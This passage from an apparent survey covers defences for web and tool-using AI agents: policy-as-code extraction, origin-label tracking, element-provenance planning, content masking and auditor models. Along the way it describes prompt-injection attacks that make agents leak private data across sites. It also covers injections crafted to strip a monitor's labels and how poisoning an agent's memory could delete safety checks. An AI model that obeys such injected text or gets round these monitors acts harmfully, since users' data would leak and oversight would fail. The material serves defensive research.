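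The medical policy also shows why a low count of finished rules can mislead. Hong and colleagues coded 23 of its 88 requirements, but 31 were out of scope because they only gave information, applied to the whole computer system or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Another 23 could not be coded. Of the remaining 34, the team coded 23, the benchmark's software already enforced one, and ten needed medical knowledge, such as the right dosage unit for each drug, which the team had no expert to supply.

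Writing rules as code seems worthwhile where it's possible. With the policy only in the agent's instructions, between 20% and 78% of runs broke at least one rule that code could have enforced. Adding the checks made such violations impossible by construction, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. GPT-5's completion rate as the car assistant rose from 59% to 72%. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent receives an error message explaining the problem and can then try something else.

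The 74% probably doesn't carry over to an agent on the open web. All five benchmarks with rules for the agent's work as a whole involved agents with a narrow job and few tools. The cancellation check works because the tool call specifies the ticket and the user, which a click doesn't do. In the web-agent benchmark that Hong and colleagues did find verifiable, each rule applies to a single task, such as asking permission before clicking "Create group" on GitLab. A person or a model would have to write new rules for every new task.

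### One sentence from GitLab's handbook

*SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) automates every step from a written document to a verdict on a web agent's action. GPT-4o first copies each policy out of the document, along with its definitions, scope and source. It then rewrites the policy in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of steps. These statements contain predicates, such as "the user deletes the data", which are true or false at a given step. Operators such as "always", "next" and "until" relate one step to another.

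One policy from GitLab's handbook says that users must not "access, modify, delete, or disseminate" confidential information belonging to GitLab or its users without authorization. Chen and colleagues print the rule that their system extracted:

$(\text{confidential} \land \lnot\,\text{authorized}) \rightarrow \lnot\,\text{delete}$

The printed rule forbids the agent from deleting data if the data is confidential and there is no authorization. A program can evaluate this instantly once it knows whether each predicate is true. But the rule covers only one of the four verbs. Other rules may cover the other three, and a reviewer would have to find them to be sure that an agent can't send confidential data to a stranger.

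Some terms have also changed meaning. The extracted definition of "confidential information" is unauthorized access to, or modification or dissemination of, protected data, which describes a violation and doesn't help identify a confidential file. The handbook covers whether a user has the right to handle the data. The predicate's description, "The user has authorized to perform actions on the data", could equally mean that the user has told the agent to go ahead. On that reading, an employee without access rights could approve the deletion by asking for it. The predicate also has one name in the list of definitions and another in the rule, which is the only one of these problems a compiler would catch.

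Rules about timing have traps of their own. Suppose a policy says that the agent must not place an order until the user confirms it. A natural translation is

$\lnot\,\text{order}\ \ \mathcal{U}\ \ \text{confirmed}$

where $\mathcal{U}$ stands for "until". In the version of the logic that Chen and colleagues use, this formula also requires the confirmation to arrive eventually. An agent that never orders anything, because the user never confirms, would break the rule.

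ShieldAgent tries to repair its rules before it uses them. GPT-4o alternates between two steps until nothing changes or the budget runs out. One step splits compound rules and rewrites vague ones so that the monitor can check them against what the agent sees and does, and the other merges rules that look redundant. Experts may then review the result.

Merging rules can also lose meaning. Datla and colleagues' pipeline merged two rules from the EU AI Act into one. The first required providers to verify and document that other data would not suffice for detecting bias, and the second required them to record why they needed sensitive data. Datla and colleagues regard these as a single obligation, but a provider could record a reason without having tried the alternatives, so it matters which version the pipeline keeps. With GPT-5 mini as the extractor, the share of relevant passages that yielded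 a rule fell from 94% to 89% when they turned merging on.

### From extracted rules to a verdict

When the web agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent looks up the rules for that type of action. It then follows a plan written by a model to check whether each predicate is true, by searching the agent's history, asking a smaller model yes-or-no questions or calling a content filter. ShieldAgent is therefore not strictly a rule-based monitor, because it applies its rules to facts supplied by models.

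The verdict allows for the possibility that some rules are wrong. Each rule $r$ has a weight $\theta_r$ learned from examples of safe and unsafe actions. With the facts held fixed, ShieldAgent compares two possible situations, one in which the agent takes the action ($a=1$) and one in which it doesn't ($a=0$):

$P(a) = \dfrac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_r \theta_r\, \mathbb{1}[\text{rule } r \text{ holds}]\Big)$

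where $Z$ makes the two probabilities add up to 1. It allows the action if $P(a{=}1) - P(a{=}0) \ge \epsilon$, with a threshold $\epsilon$ that the operator can adjust.

Suppose only the deletion rule applies, its weight is 2, and the agent wants to delete a confidential file without authorization. Deleting breaks the rule and scores $e^0 = 1$, while refraining scores $e^2 \approx 7.4$. The probabilities are therefore 0.12 and 0.88, a difference of −0.76. With a threshold of −0.1, ShieldAgent blocks the deletion. If training had given the rule a weight of only 0.1, the difference would be −0.05 and ShieldAgent would allow it. Chen and colleagues use weights because treating every extracted rule as absolute can cause many false alarms, but with weights, breaking a rule no longer guarantees a block.

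ShieldAgent's results date from the time of GPT-4o and are now mainly of historical interest. The test set has 3,110 recorded runs on six web environments, half of them safe and half unsafe. On average over two types of attack, ShieldAgent was right about 91% of the time and flagged 4.8% of the safe runs. When GPT-4o received the whole policy and judged each run, it was right about 75% of the time. Checking every rule separately with GPT-4o raised that to 82%, but the share of safe runs flagged rose to between 15% and 18%, because even a small chance of error on each rule adds up over hundreds of rules.

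ShieldAgent took just over 30 seconds per run, less than half as long as checking each rule separately but about five times as long as the single prompt. In live use, it checked each step and sent feedback to the agent. The share of successful tasks that also complied with the policy rose from 46.8% to 65.3% on the shopping site and from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab, where about half the successful tasks still broke a policy.

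### Checking code for each request

An operator with only a handful of rules may not need a permanent library of them. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) has a model write a new checking program for each request. The model receives the operator's rules, the user's request and a log of what the agent proposes to do. It writes a plan that picks out the relevant rule and facts, turns the plan into Python code, and runs the code to get a verdict. The model uses similar cases stored in a memory as examples, and it can try to fix the code if it crashes.

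To test this on web agents, Xiang and colleagues created Mind2Web-SC, a set of 200 web tasks with made-up user profiles and six rules, such as no car rental without a driver's license and no hotel booking for anyone under 18. The monitor should deny half of the actions. The table shows the share of correct verdicts for three ways of using the same rules with the same model.

| Model | Rules in the agent's own instructions | Separate model judges without code | GuardAgent |
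|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 52.5% | 76.5% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.0% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.5% | 80.5% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4 | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% |

These models are old, but comparing the columns is still useful because only the method differs between them. Code helped in every row, though by only 3 points with Llama 3.1. With GPT-4, GuardAgent flagged no permitted actions but missed one forbidden action in five. It did worst on the rule that limits searches for films, music and videos to users in certain countries, because it didn't recognise that the rule applied to the request, an error that correct code can't fix.

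The precision and recall that Xiang and colleagues report for GuardAgent imply that it wrongly denied about 8 of the 100 permitted actions with Llama 3.3 and about 14 with Llama 3.1. These figures don't fit their claim that GuardAgent did not affect the agents' performance on permitted tasks.

The test is also easier than real use in some respects. The profile states the user's age and whether they have a license, so the monitor never has to obtain this information. Xiang and colleagues supplied a ready-made function for checking rules and three worked examples. The benchmark also doesn't test resistance to prompt injection. One of its six rules, that unvaccinated users can't book flights, already looks dated, which illustrates that rules need upkeep.

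AgentSpec, a rule language for agents in general, keeps the rules fixed between requests. Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check and what to do if they hold, such as stopping the action or asking the user. A developer can write the rules or have a language model draft them. A reviewer can read them before a task starts, and enforcing them doesn't depend on a model writing correct code during the task.

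### Conditions that disappear and rules that block too much

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy measured how often a language model correctly translates access rules from ordinary English into code. They had a Claude model write each of 372 rules in Rego, a widely used language for access policies. They counted a result as correct only if the code compiled, passed a style check, allowed a request it should allow and refused one it should refuse. A single prompt gave correct code for 15.3% of the rules. A longer pipeline, which first extracts who may do what to which resource and under what conditions, reached 50.3%.

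Most of the gap comes from sentences for which the single prompt returned no code. On the 77 sentences where both methods produced code, the figures were 74.0% and 90.9%. The pipeline rejected 166 of the 372 sentences because it couldn't identify a subject, an action or a resource, although the dataset's annotators had marked all three.

The errors in the code are more worrying than the refusals because they can go unnoticed. "The assigned nurse may view the record" can turn into a rule that lets any nurse view it. A qualifier such as "for their team" may be dropped. A prohibition may become code that allows nothing by default but has no rule against the forbidden action. The single prompt got 3 of 8 prohibitions right and kept the condition in 2 of 5 rules about a person's own records. The pipeline got 7 of the 8 prohibitions right and kept the condition in all 5 of the other rules, partly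 because fixed checks look for phrases such as "their own" and send the code back if the condition is missing. There are too few cases to tell how common these errors are.

Even the 50.3% may be too high. The pipeline derives the tests from its own interpretation of the sentence, so the tests can repeat any mistake in that interpretation. It also adjusts the test of a permitted request to satisfy every condition in the generated code, so a rule with an extra condition that nobody asked for would pass.

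Datla and colleagues tested meaning more directly by comparing their pipeline's rules with rules that people had written. Their best version, which used GPT-5 mini and a second model call to find and repair errors, produced rules for 94% of the relevant passages. But on a scale from 0 to 1, its conditions, which state when a rule applies, scored only 0.43 for similarity to the human ones, and its requirements scored 0.56. A model did the scoring, and different wording may explain part of the gap. Still, the low scores fit the typical failures they list, which include dropped qualifiers, nested exceptions and blurred differences between "may", "should" and "shall".

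A permission that leaves out a condition is too broad, and so is a prohibition that leaves out an exception. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, show the second problem in detail because they print their generated rules. They had Gemini 3 Pro turn the 88 medical requirements into rules in Cedar, another policy language. A program checked the syntax and looked for contradictions, and a second model judged whether the rules matched the text. Claude Opus 4.7 added rules from Hong and colleagues' software.

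The policy says not to retry a failed write if that could duplicate a record, unless the agent can confirm that the first attempt had no effect. The Cedar rule forbids every such retry, because nothing in the recorded runs would show that confirmation. "Retrieve only what's needed" became a ban on requesting more than 50 entries at once. The policy also says that the user must review the patient's allergies before the agent orders a drug. The monitor treats this as done if an earlier user message matches a pattern of words such as "checked" or "reviewed", which a doctor might use about something else.

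Two of the rules together block every routine order that states its priority. One forbids the priority "stat", meaning immediate, unless the user said the order was urgent. The other, taken from the earlier software, forbids any priority except "stat". A nurse would probably run into this problem within an hour, but a search for logical contradictions would miss it because the rules don't strictly contradict each other. An urgent order can pass, and so can one that leaves the priority blank.

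Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through the rules. In ordinary tasks, where no one was trying to manipulate the agent, the rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which it tried to write to a patient's record. Mondl and colleagues attribute the high rate to these rules covering more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones. Many of the blocks may be correct, since the most frequent reason was that nobody had confirmed the entry. But they didn't measure whether an agent could still do its job under these rules, and a monitor that refused every write would have scored about the same. They acknowledge that developers tend to switch off protections that get in the way too often.

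### Rules that change while the agent runs

Some systems revise their rules as they run, which should reduce the work of maintaining them. HarmonyGuard, a system for web agents, uses one model to extract policies from documents and update them as new threats appear. AGrail (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) stores a list of safety checks for each type of action. When the agent proposes an action, one copy of a language model retrieves the stored checks for similar actions and revises, merges or adds to them. A second copy carries out the checks, sometimes using tools, and deletes those it classifies as redundant, wrong or too restrictive. The system then saves the updated list.

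With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, AGrail let through none of the attacks from AdvWeb, a method that hides misleading text in web pages. Another method, EIA, inserts hidden page elements to collect users' data. Luo and colleagues picked EIA attacks that had succeeded against the unprotected agent, and an average of 17% still succeeded with AGrail in place. But those attacks did not target AGrail's memory.

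A memory of this kind gives attackers a new target. AGrail's updates can take into account what the agent observes, which for a web agent includes text written by strangers. If such text led the second model to conclude that a check was blocking legitimate work, the model could delete the check, and similar actions would then go unchecked in later tasks too. Luo and colleagues report no such attack, but Chen and colleagues produced some of the unsafe runs in their test set with an existing attack that plants misleading examples in an agent's memory.

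The safest source of rules is text that an attacker can't edit. Meng and colleagues choose permissions from the user's request and ready-made policies before the agent opens any page. ShieldAgent takes its rules from laws, company handbooks and the user's own constraints. Extracting rules from a website's terms of use would be riskier, because the owner of a malicious site could write terms that permit the attack. An operator can still let a model propose rule changes during a task, as long as the old rules stay in force until a person approves the changes.

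### What reviewers still have to do

Having a language model write the rules saves typing, but it may save much less of the thinking. If the figure of 5 to 8 minutes per rule applied to the 372 access rules, writing them by hand would take 31 to 50 hours. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's pipeline would leave 185 of them unfinished, which is 15 to 25 hours of work. Reviewing the other 187 at two minutes each would take another six hours, though the two minutes are a guess, since none of these studies timed a review. On these rough assumptions, the pipeline saves about a third of the time.

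Two minutes may also be too few, because the reviewer has to compare the rule with its source sentence and look for a missing "unless". A readable language such as Cedar helps, but some rules depend on other code that also has to be checked. For example, Mondl and colleagues' rule on backdated entries uses a flag for whether the user authorized an earlier date, and a separate program sets that flag. Omissions are even harder to find, since a reviewer who sees only the generated rules can't notice a policy that the model skipped. Finding one requires going back to the original document, which was already the slow part of the work.

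In several of these pipelines, a second model does some of this checking. When Datla and colleagues added a checking and repair step with GPT-5 mini, the similarity of the requirements to the human versions rose from 0.54 to 0.56, while that of the conditions fell from 0.44 to 0.43. Newer models will probably do better at both, but they still can't know which exceptions a company intended and never wrote down.

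## Rules built on the browser's own security boundaries

Browsers already enforce the same-origin policy on every website, without anyone writing security rules for that site. The policy stops a script on a page from one origin from reading pages from another. An origin is the combination of a web address's scheme (such as https), host name and port number. Two product pages in the same shop normally share an origin, but the http and https versions of a page don't, and neither do addresses with and without "www". Because the browser only compares these three values, the policy works equally well on a new site.

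Suppose a malicious page embeds a page from the user's bank in a frame. The user can see the account balance, but the malicious page's scripts can't read it. The user can still copy the balance and paste it elsewhere, because the same-origin policy only restricts transfers that software makes without the user's involvement.

### How an agent carries data between sites

A web agent can read both pages and type into either, so it can move data between them even though the policy prevents scripts from doing so. In the attack that Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out on ChatGPT Atlas, the user asks for a summary of a malicious page that has a sensitive site embedded in a frame. The agent reads the frame, follows the injected instructions and enters the summary in a form that goes to the attacker. This attack only works if the sensitive site lets other sites embed it. An advertisement's frame can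 also use the agent to steal data from the page around it.

An attacker can also succeed without frames, because the agent keeps a history of what it has read. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOPBench, a benchmark that measures the resulting leaks. The agent first completes a task on a page with invented private data, such as a bank or pharmacy account. It then moves to a page modeled on X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit or Google Forms that contains an injection. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted.

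ChatGPT Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser running on GPT-5.4, leaked data from a personnel system to Reddit in 3% of runs, and in 49% when software refined the injected text over repeated attempts. On Google Forms, most leak rates were 100% even without refinement, perhaps because people normally type personal details into forms.

BrowserOS also moved data without an attacker. When the user asked it to summarize a page with an embedded frame and put the summary in a text box, it always included the frame's contents. Wang and colleagues count this as a violation. The user asked for a summary of the whole page but may not have realized that part of it came from another site. The researchers observed no leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other, with no injection and no frame.

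### SOPGuard: labels that follow the data

SOPGuard, the defence that Wang and colleagues propose, applies the same-origin policy to the agent itself. Whenever the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with a label for its origin. If the agent derives something new from it, such as a summary or an average, the result inherits the labels of everything that went into it. Before the agent types a text $x$ into a page with origin $o_k$, SOPGuard looks up the text's labels $O_x$ and interrupts if

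$\exists\, o \in O_x : o \neq o_k$

The monitor interrupts if any part of the text came from a different origin. The user then sees both origins and can approve or deny the transfer. A user who had asked the agent to send a delivery address to a friend on Discord would approve it.

The difficult part is determining which sources went into a new text. SOPGuard prompts the agent's own model to identify the stored items it used. If SOPGuard instead attached the label of every site in the agent's history, a visit to the bank would cause a warning at every later Reddit comment. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3, the resulting labels scored at least 0.955 for overlap with those of human annotators, where 1 is a perfect match, even with ten origins involved. GPT-5.4 mini was less accurate. SOPGuard's final comparison is a fixed rule, but like ShieldAgent's rules, it relies on facts from a model.

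With SOPGuard installed, BrowserOS had no violations on SOPBench. Its success rates on four sets of ordinary tasks did not change measurably, and the tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. However, a transfer that the user approves does not count as a violation, so the result excludes any harm from users who click "Approve" out of habit.

The zero violation rate also comes from attacks that did not target SOPGuard. In another 100 cases, Wang and colleagues used injections that also tried to make the model omit the other site's label. Hand-written injections had almost no effect. Automatically refined ones raised the violation rate slightly but needed many more attempts.

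### Agent Origin Sets: lists of permitted sites

SOPGuard lets the agent go anywhere and checks what it writes, whereas Chrome's Agent Origin Sets limit where the agent can go. In the design Parker describes, Chrome keeps two lists of origins for each task: read-only origins, whose content the agent may read, and read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. Chrome doesn't show the model any frame whose origin is on neither list.

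The planning model can propose new origins, but a separate gating function decides whether they are relevant to the task. This function doesn't receive untrusted web content, so injected instructions can't reach it directly. When the agent tries to open an unlisted origin, or a page sends the browser to one, a variant of Chrome's User Alignment Critic decides whether to allow it. An agent can also leak private data by putting it in the URL of a page it opens, so a fixed rule restricts model-written URLs to known, public ones.

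Suppose the agent collects ingredients from a recipe site and orders them from a grocer. The recipe site could be listed as read-only and the grocer as read-writable. An injection in a recipe then couldn't make the agent open the user's mailbox, but it could still influence what goes into the cart. If the task also needed the mailbox, the lists would not prevent the agent from copying an email into a form on the grocer's site, because they control access to sites and, unlike SOPGuard, don't track individual pieces of data.

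When Parker published the design in December 2025, Google had built only a simpler version that tracked the read-writable set. It planned to tune the gating to reduce unnecessary interruptions and improve security. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome with Gemini in the following two months and found that it still met the preconditions for their attack.

Berschadski wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* (August 2026) that Chrome limits the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task". He doesn't mention a separate read-only list, so it's unclear whether Google has finished the original design. Neither he nor Parker reports how many attacks the lists stop or how often they interfere with harmless tasks.

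### INTACT: who wrote each element

Hiding unrelated frames leaves in place whatever third parties add directly to the page. If an advertiser's script adds a button to a shop's page, the browser treats the button as the shop's own. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, tested the browser's attribution on the landing pages of 1,270 websites. It missed 58.7% of the elements that third parties had created or changed, including 90% of those that accept text. According to Iqbal, Chrome's frame hiding has the same gap.

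Iqbal's system, INTACT, starts a small program before the page's own scripts run. The program records which script creates or changes each element, and treats any change it can't trace as untrusted. INTACT then applies 76 fixed rules to determine what each element can do, and 14 more to adjust the result for the element's surroundings. A link can open a page and a form can send its fields, but a heading can do nothing unless it sits inside a link or button. Since these rules follow the HTML standard, they apply to every website, whereas Meng and colleagues had to name GitLab's operations one by one. Custom elements are the exception because their behavior depends on the site's scripts, so INTACT leaves them unusable unless the page declares a standard role for them.

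INTACT also changes how the agent plans. It first splits the page into chunks of about 1,500 characters and has the model choose the best one for the task. It then shows the model one element of that chunk at a time, together with the user's request and a log of the operations chosen so far. The log contains no text from other elements.

In one example, the user wants to search Sam's Club for paper towels. The model first receives the search field and decides to type the query. When it later receives a button labeled "Search", it decides to click because the log records that it has just typed in the same form.

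The software, not the model, links each decision to an element. If the current element is an injected note with an instruction to click something else, the model can only propose an action on the note itself. A plain note can't be clicked, so the software rejects the step. If the element can be clicked but belongs to a third party, INTACT asks the user before acting.

### Attacks on 1,091 real pages

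To test this, Iqbal inserted one attack into each of 1,091 real pages and told the model to obey injected instructions, so the results don't depend on how well the model resists them. About half the attacks told the agent to act on an element that belonged to someone else. The others told it to copy data from the page into the attacker's input field. The table shows how many attacks led to a step in the agent's plan.

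| Goal of the attack | Attacks | Planner that reads the whole page | INTACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on another party's element | 545 | 404 (74%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Copy data into the attacker's field | 546 | 393 (72%) | 132 (24%) |
| Total | 1,091 | 797 (73.1%) | 140 (12.8%) |

The steps counted in the conventional planner's percentages would simply run, while those counted in INTACT's would at most lead to a request for the user's consent. In most of the 132 cases in the second row, INTACT's planner proposed clicking the attacker's "Continue" button, which looked like the next step of a form. The conventional planner copied the data in 345 cases, but INTACT's never did, because it had no access to the rest of the page when it chose what to do with the attacker's field.

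INTACT would rarely interrupt harmless work. Only 112 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks involved a step on a third-party element, and in 58 of those the element was a cookie or consent dialog. Another 22 were arguably false alarms, because the site stored some of its own content under a different domain name.

How much INTACT reduces the agent's usefulness is harder to judge. Iqbal had a model rate both planners' plans without carrying them out. The model rated only the conventional planner's plan appropriate on 40 tasks, which is 3.7% of all tasks but 6.5% of the 611 for which it reached a verdict on both plans. It also rated 10% of all INTACT's plans inappropriate, compared with 5% for the conventional planner. INTACT can't compare values in different elements, so it couldn't pick the cheapest of several T-shirts.

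INTACT is also slow, with a median planning time of 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that running the model calls in parallel would reduce this to 12.5 seconds, but he has not built that version.

Comments and reviews are another problem, because INTACT trusts whatever the site's own server delivers. That presumably includes the kind of Reddit comment that redirected Comet. Such a comment still couldn't influence decisions about other elements, but INTACT would let the agent click a link inside it without asking the user.

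### Labels for reviews and comments

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hides comments, reviews and any other region that the site's owner can't vouch for, replacing each with a placeholder such as "review 2". If the agent needs information from a review, it sends a question to a second model that reads only that review. The answer must be yes or no, a number, a date or one of at most ten options that the agent has listed. An injection in the review may corrupt the answer, but it can't pass an instruction to the agent. The second model can return ordinary text only if the user approves it.

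On ten purpose-built websites, agents completed as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. The researchers also strengthened the WASP attacks on GitLab and tested them on Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time without a defence, 8% with a warning in the agent's instructions and never with masking.

This guarantee requires a correct label for every element, which brings back a modest amount of site-by-site work. Nikolić and colleagues needed 15 to 30 selectors per site for GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com. But when they deliberately mislabeled one element, the issue description that contained the attacks, 6% of the attacks succeeded. A single wrong label can therefore make masking about as weak as a warning, since 12 attack goals are too few to distinguish 6% from the warning's 8%.

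A language model can write the labels instead. To protect the model from injections, the researchers removed all text from the page and gave it only the structure. The model found every kind of untrusted element on Reddit, but missed about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab. One missed element can be enough for an attack, so automatic labels can't offer the same guarantee.

Prismata, the system that Villa and Tan (2026), in *Prismata*, describe, also has a model infer the labels but tries to limit the damage from mistakes. It views the page as a tree, in which a "Reply" button might sit inside a review, which sits inside a reviews section. A model works down from the top and decides who is responsible for each level before it can see the next. Once it has labeled the section as user content, nothing inside can have a higher level of trust. A separate check considers each button, link or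 field with only the user's task and the levels above it in view, and decides whether the task needs it. The element gets the lower of the two permissions:

$\text{cap}(e) = \min(\text{cap}_{\text{task}}(e),\ \text{cap}_{\text{author}}(e))$

An injection in a review therefore can't influence the decision about the account settings button, because the review isn't above that button in the tree. The danger is untrusted text that sits above a button with no earlier clue, such as the heading "Reviews", that it is untrusted. Villa and Tan found only 94 such cases among 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on real pages.

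In tests with three kinds of deceptive pop-up, Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, it also reduced the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks from 29.9% to 26.6%, so the agent lost about one in nine of the tasks it could otherwise do.

INTACT, Untrusted Content Masking and Prismata assume that the website itself is honest. They offer little protection from a fraudulent shop, which can put its instructions in the parts of the page that these systems trust. SOPGuard doesn't need this assumption, and its benchmark includes forms that the attacker owns.

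### Wrong actions on permitted sites

None of these boundaries shows whether the user wanted a particular action. If the agent orders a large T-shirt instead of a medium one, it uses the shop's own buttons on a permitted origin and moves no data between sites. INTACT can detect that a button sends a request, but Iqbal leaves it to a separate layer to determine whether the request is a purchase. Prismata's task check can disable the account settings while the agent is shopping, but it still has to enable the order button. Villa and Tan exclude attacks that stay within the task, such as fake reviews that steer the agent to a particular product.

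Malicious actions can also stay within one site. Zingrillo and colleagues tested host-level limits, which stopped none of the attacks on a site the agent needed for its task. A list of permitted origins would do no better against malicious actions that stay on one site.

Even an attack that spans two sites can get past these rules. In the attacks Hossen tested, the agent reads injected text on one origin, follows a link to a consent page on another and approves access the user never asked for. The approval is a click, so SOPGuard has no typed text to check. Chrome's lists would allow it if both sites were relevant to the task, and INTACT's threat model excludes attacks that span several pages. To reject the click, a monitor would have to compare the access it grants with what the user asked for.

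## Auditor models that judge each proposed action

An auditor model can make this comparison without site-specific rules by reading the user's request, the page and the proposed action. Auditors make many mistakes even when nobody is trying to influence them, and their accuracy depends heavily on the questions and information designers give them.

### Three questions about one action

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a simple auditor for tool-using agents. The auditor receives the user's original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the complete proposed tool call and notes on the tool's effects, but not the agent's reasoning. It answers "allow" or "block", and if it fails, the call is blocked by default. Any block ends the task.

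Designers ask auditors whether an action is consequential, whether it breaks a policy, or whether it serves the user's task. The answers can differ. Ordering a T-shirt the user asked for is consequential but serves the task, and it may break an employer's purchasing policy if the order goes through the employer's account. Opening the shop's "About us" page is harmless but probably doesn't serve the task.

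The information an auditor needs depends on what it checks. In WebGuard, Zheng and colleagues' auditors assess the consequences of an action, so they receive the page, its address, the proposed action and the definitions of the risk levels, but not the user's request. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, PolicyGuard-4B, to detect policy violations. It receives a policy and a written list of actions but no picture of the page. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) built DeAction to check actions against the task. It receives the request, a summary of the earlier steps, a screenshot and the proposed action.

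### WebGuard: predicting consequences

WebGuard contains 4,939 labeled actions from 193 real websites. Annotators spent up to an hour on each site looking for actions that change something, and other annotators then reviewed the labels. A little over a fifth of the actions are labeled high risk, such as posting a review, which other people can then read. Typing the review is labeled safe, and logging out is labeled low risk.

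Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that can read screenshots, on 1,982 of these actions. They then tested it on four sets of actions unseen in training. The last column of the table gives the recall of OpenAI's o3, which they prompted without fine-tuning. It shows the better of o3's results with screenshots and with accessibility trees.

| Test set | Actions | Accuracy before and after training | High-risk recall before and after training | High-risk recall of o3 |
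|---|---|---|---|---|
| New actions on familiar sites | 495 | 39% → 87% | 20% → 83% | 43% |
| New sites of familiar kinds | 650 | 43% → 88% | 21% → 90% | 51% |
| Rarely visited sites | 143 | 27% → 85% | 14% → 86% | 31% |
| Social and entertainment sites, absent from training | 1,669 | 38% → 75% | 22% → 67% | 39% |

The trained auditor did well on obscure websites but much worse on unfamiliar types of site, where it missed a third of the high-risk actions. A smaller model trained on accessibility trees had higher recall there (76.5%) but lower accuracy (68.4%). The choice between them depends on how much the user minds interruptions. The published results don't include a false positive rate, so they don't show how often either model would interrupt harmless browsing.

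The prompted models' scores date from 2025 and are now outdated. Across the four test sets, o3 was right about 62% of the time at best. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason at length before answering usually raised its accuracy but lowered its recall for high-risk actions, so selecting by accuracy alone would have meant choosing the version that missed more of those actions.

### Form steps and the "Checkout" button

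Two kinds of error recurred. In the first, the auditor judges a step by the process it belongs to rather than by its own effect. For example, during a US passport application, the agent proposes to tick a box acknowledging the privacy terms. The auditor rated this step as risky, but the correct label is safe because the user can untick the box and nothing is final until the agent clicks "Submit".

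The other error is to judge a button by its label. On a booking site, the agent proposed to click "Checkout", which only opens the next page and doesn't commit the user to anything. The auditor rated the click as high risk. A user who wanted to approve only high-risk actions would have to approve both this click and the later payment.

Some of these errors may be unavoidable. WebGuard's annotators could click a button and revise its label after they saw what happened, whereas an auditor has to decide beforehand. *MobileGrail* (2026), a guardrail for agents on phones, allows for this in its labeling rules. They permit blocking at a button that looked as if it would complete an unauthorized operation but instead opened an unexpected confirmation screen. Buttons that say "Review", "Continue" or "Next" don't qualify, because their wording shows that another step follows.

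A harmless-looking label can also hide a consequence. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) deals with pages where an action fits the task but selected options or saved settings add something the user never authorized. For example, if a shop has pre-selected a paid membership, ordering a T-shirt also buys the membership. The auditor has to examine the rest of the page as well as the button to notice this.

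Zheng and colleagues suggest giving auditors a better model of how websites respond, to help them predict what a click will do. Results have been mixed. *SafePred* (2026), which predicts an action's consequences before judging it, reports clear improvements when a strong model makes the predictions, but it still fails when the reasoning or the policy is poor. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that the predictions can be unreliable, and that even reliable ones may not make decisions safer.

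### A budget spread over several purchases

Some policies can't be checked one action at a time. In an example from Wen and colleagues, an agent shopping for a party must not buy alcohol, must not buy more than one cake and must not spend more than 200 dollars in total. Suppose it places separate orders for 80, 70 and 60 dollars. Each order is well within the limit, and so are the first two together:

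$80 + 70 = 150 \le 200, \qquad 80 + 70 + 60 = 210 > 200$

An auditor that receives only the third order would allow it. If it also receives the history, including the prices, it can block the order in time. PolicyGuard-4B's input consists of short descriptions such as "Click button 'Search'", which Wen and colleagues acknowledge may omit context from the page. If the amounts are available, a fixed rule can add them up more reliably than a language model. An auditor is more useful for the ban on alcohol, since a rule would need a list of every product that contains alcohol.

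Wen and colleagues built PolicyGuardBench to train and test auditors on such policies. They took 733 recordings of a web agent working on test websites, had GPT-4o derive policies from them, and paired recordings with policies to get 59,997 cases. About 42% of the cases are violations. A language model assigned most of the labels by following human examples. When people relabeled 287 cases, they agreed with 89.8% of the original labels.

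This agreement rate makes the best scores hard to tell apart. PolicyGuard-4B reached 90.1% accuracy, up from 69.0% before training. Llama 3.3 70B reached 90.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89.8%, both without special training. The small model's clearest advantage is its speed. It takes 22.5 milliseconds per case, compared with 305 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1,238 for Claude Sonnet 4. Llama Guard 3 and 4, which Meta trained to detect harmful content, did worse than random guessing because they gave nearly every case the same label.

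PolicyGuard-4B transferred well to unfamiliar websites. When Wen and colleagues left one of the five types of site out of the training data, average accuracy fell only from 93.3% on the familiar types to 90.8% on the omitted one. WebGuard's drop was much larger, perhaps because comparing a list of actions with a written rule requires less knowledge of a website than predicting what a button does. The five types also include both a shop and the administration pages of a shop, so the omitted site may not have been entirely new.

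PolicyGuard-4B made 1,091 errors on the 12,000 test cases, and 90.3% of them were missed violations. If violations were as common in the test set as in the whole benchmark, it caught about 81% of violations and wrongly flagged about 1.5% of compliant cases. It sometimes failed to distinguish clicking on a text box from typing in it, or to detect that a final confirmation was missing. The error rate was slightly higher for recordings with more than nine steps (10.0%) than for shorter ones (8.4%).

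### Judging before the task is finished

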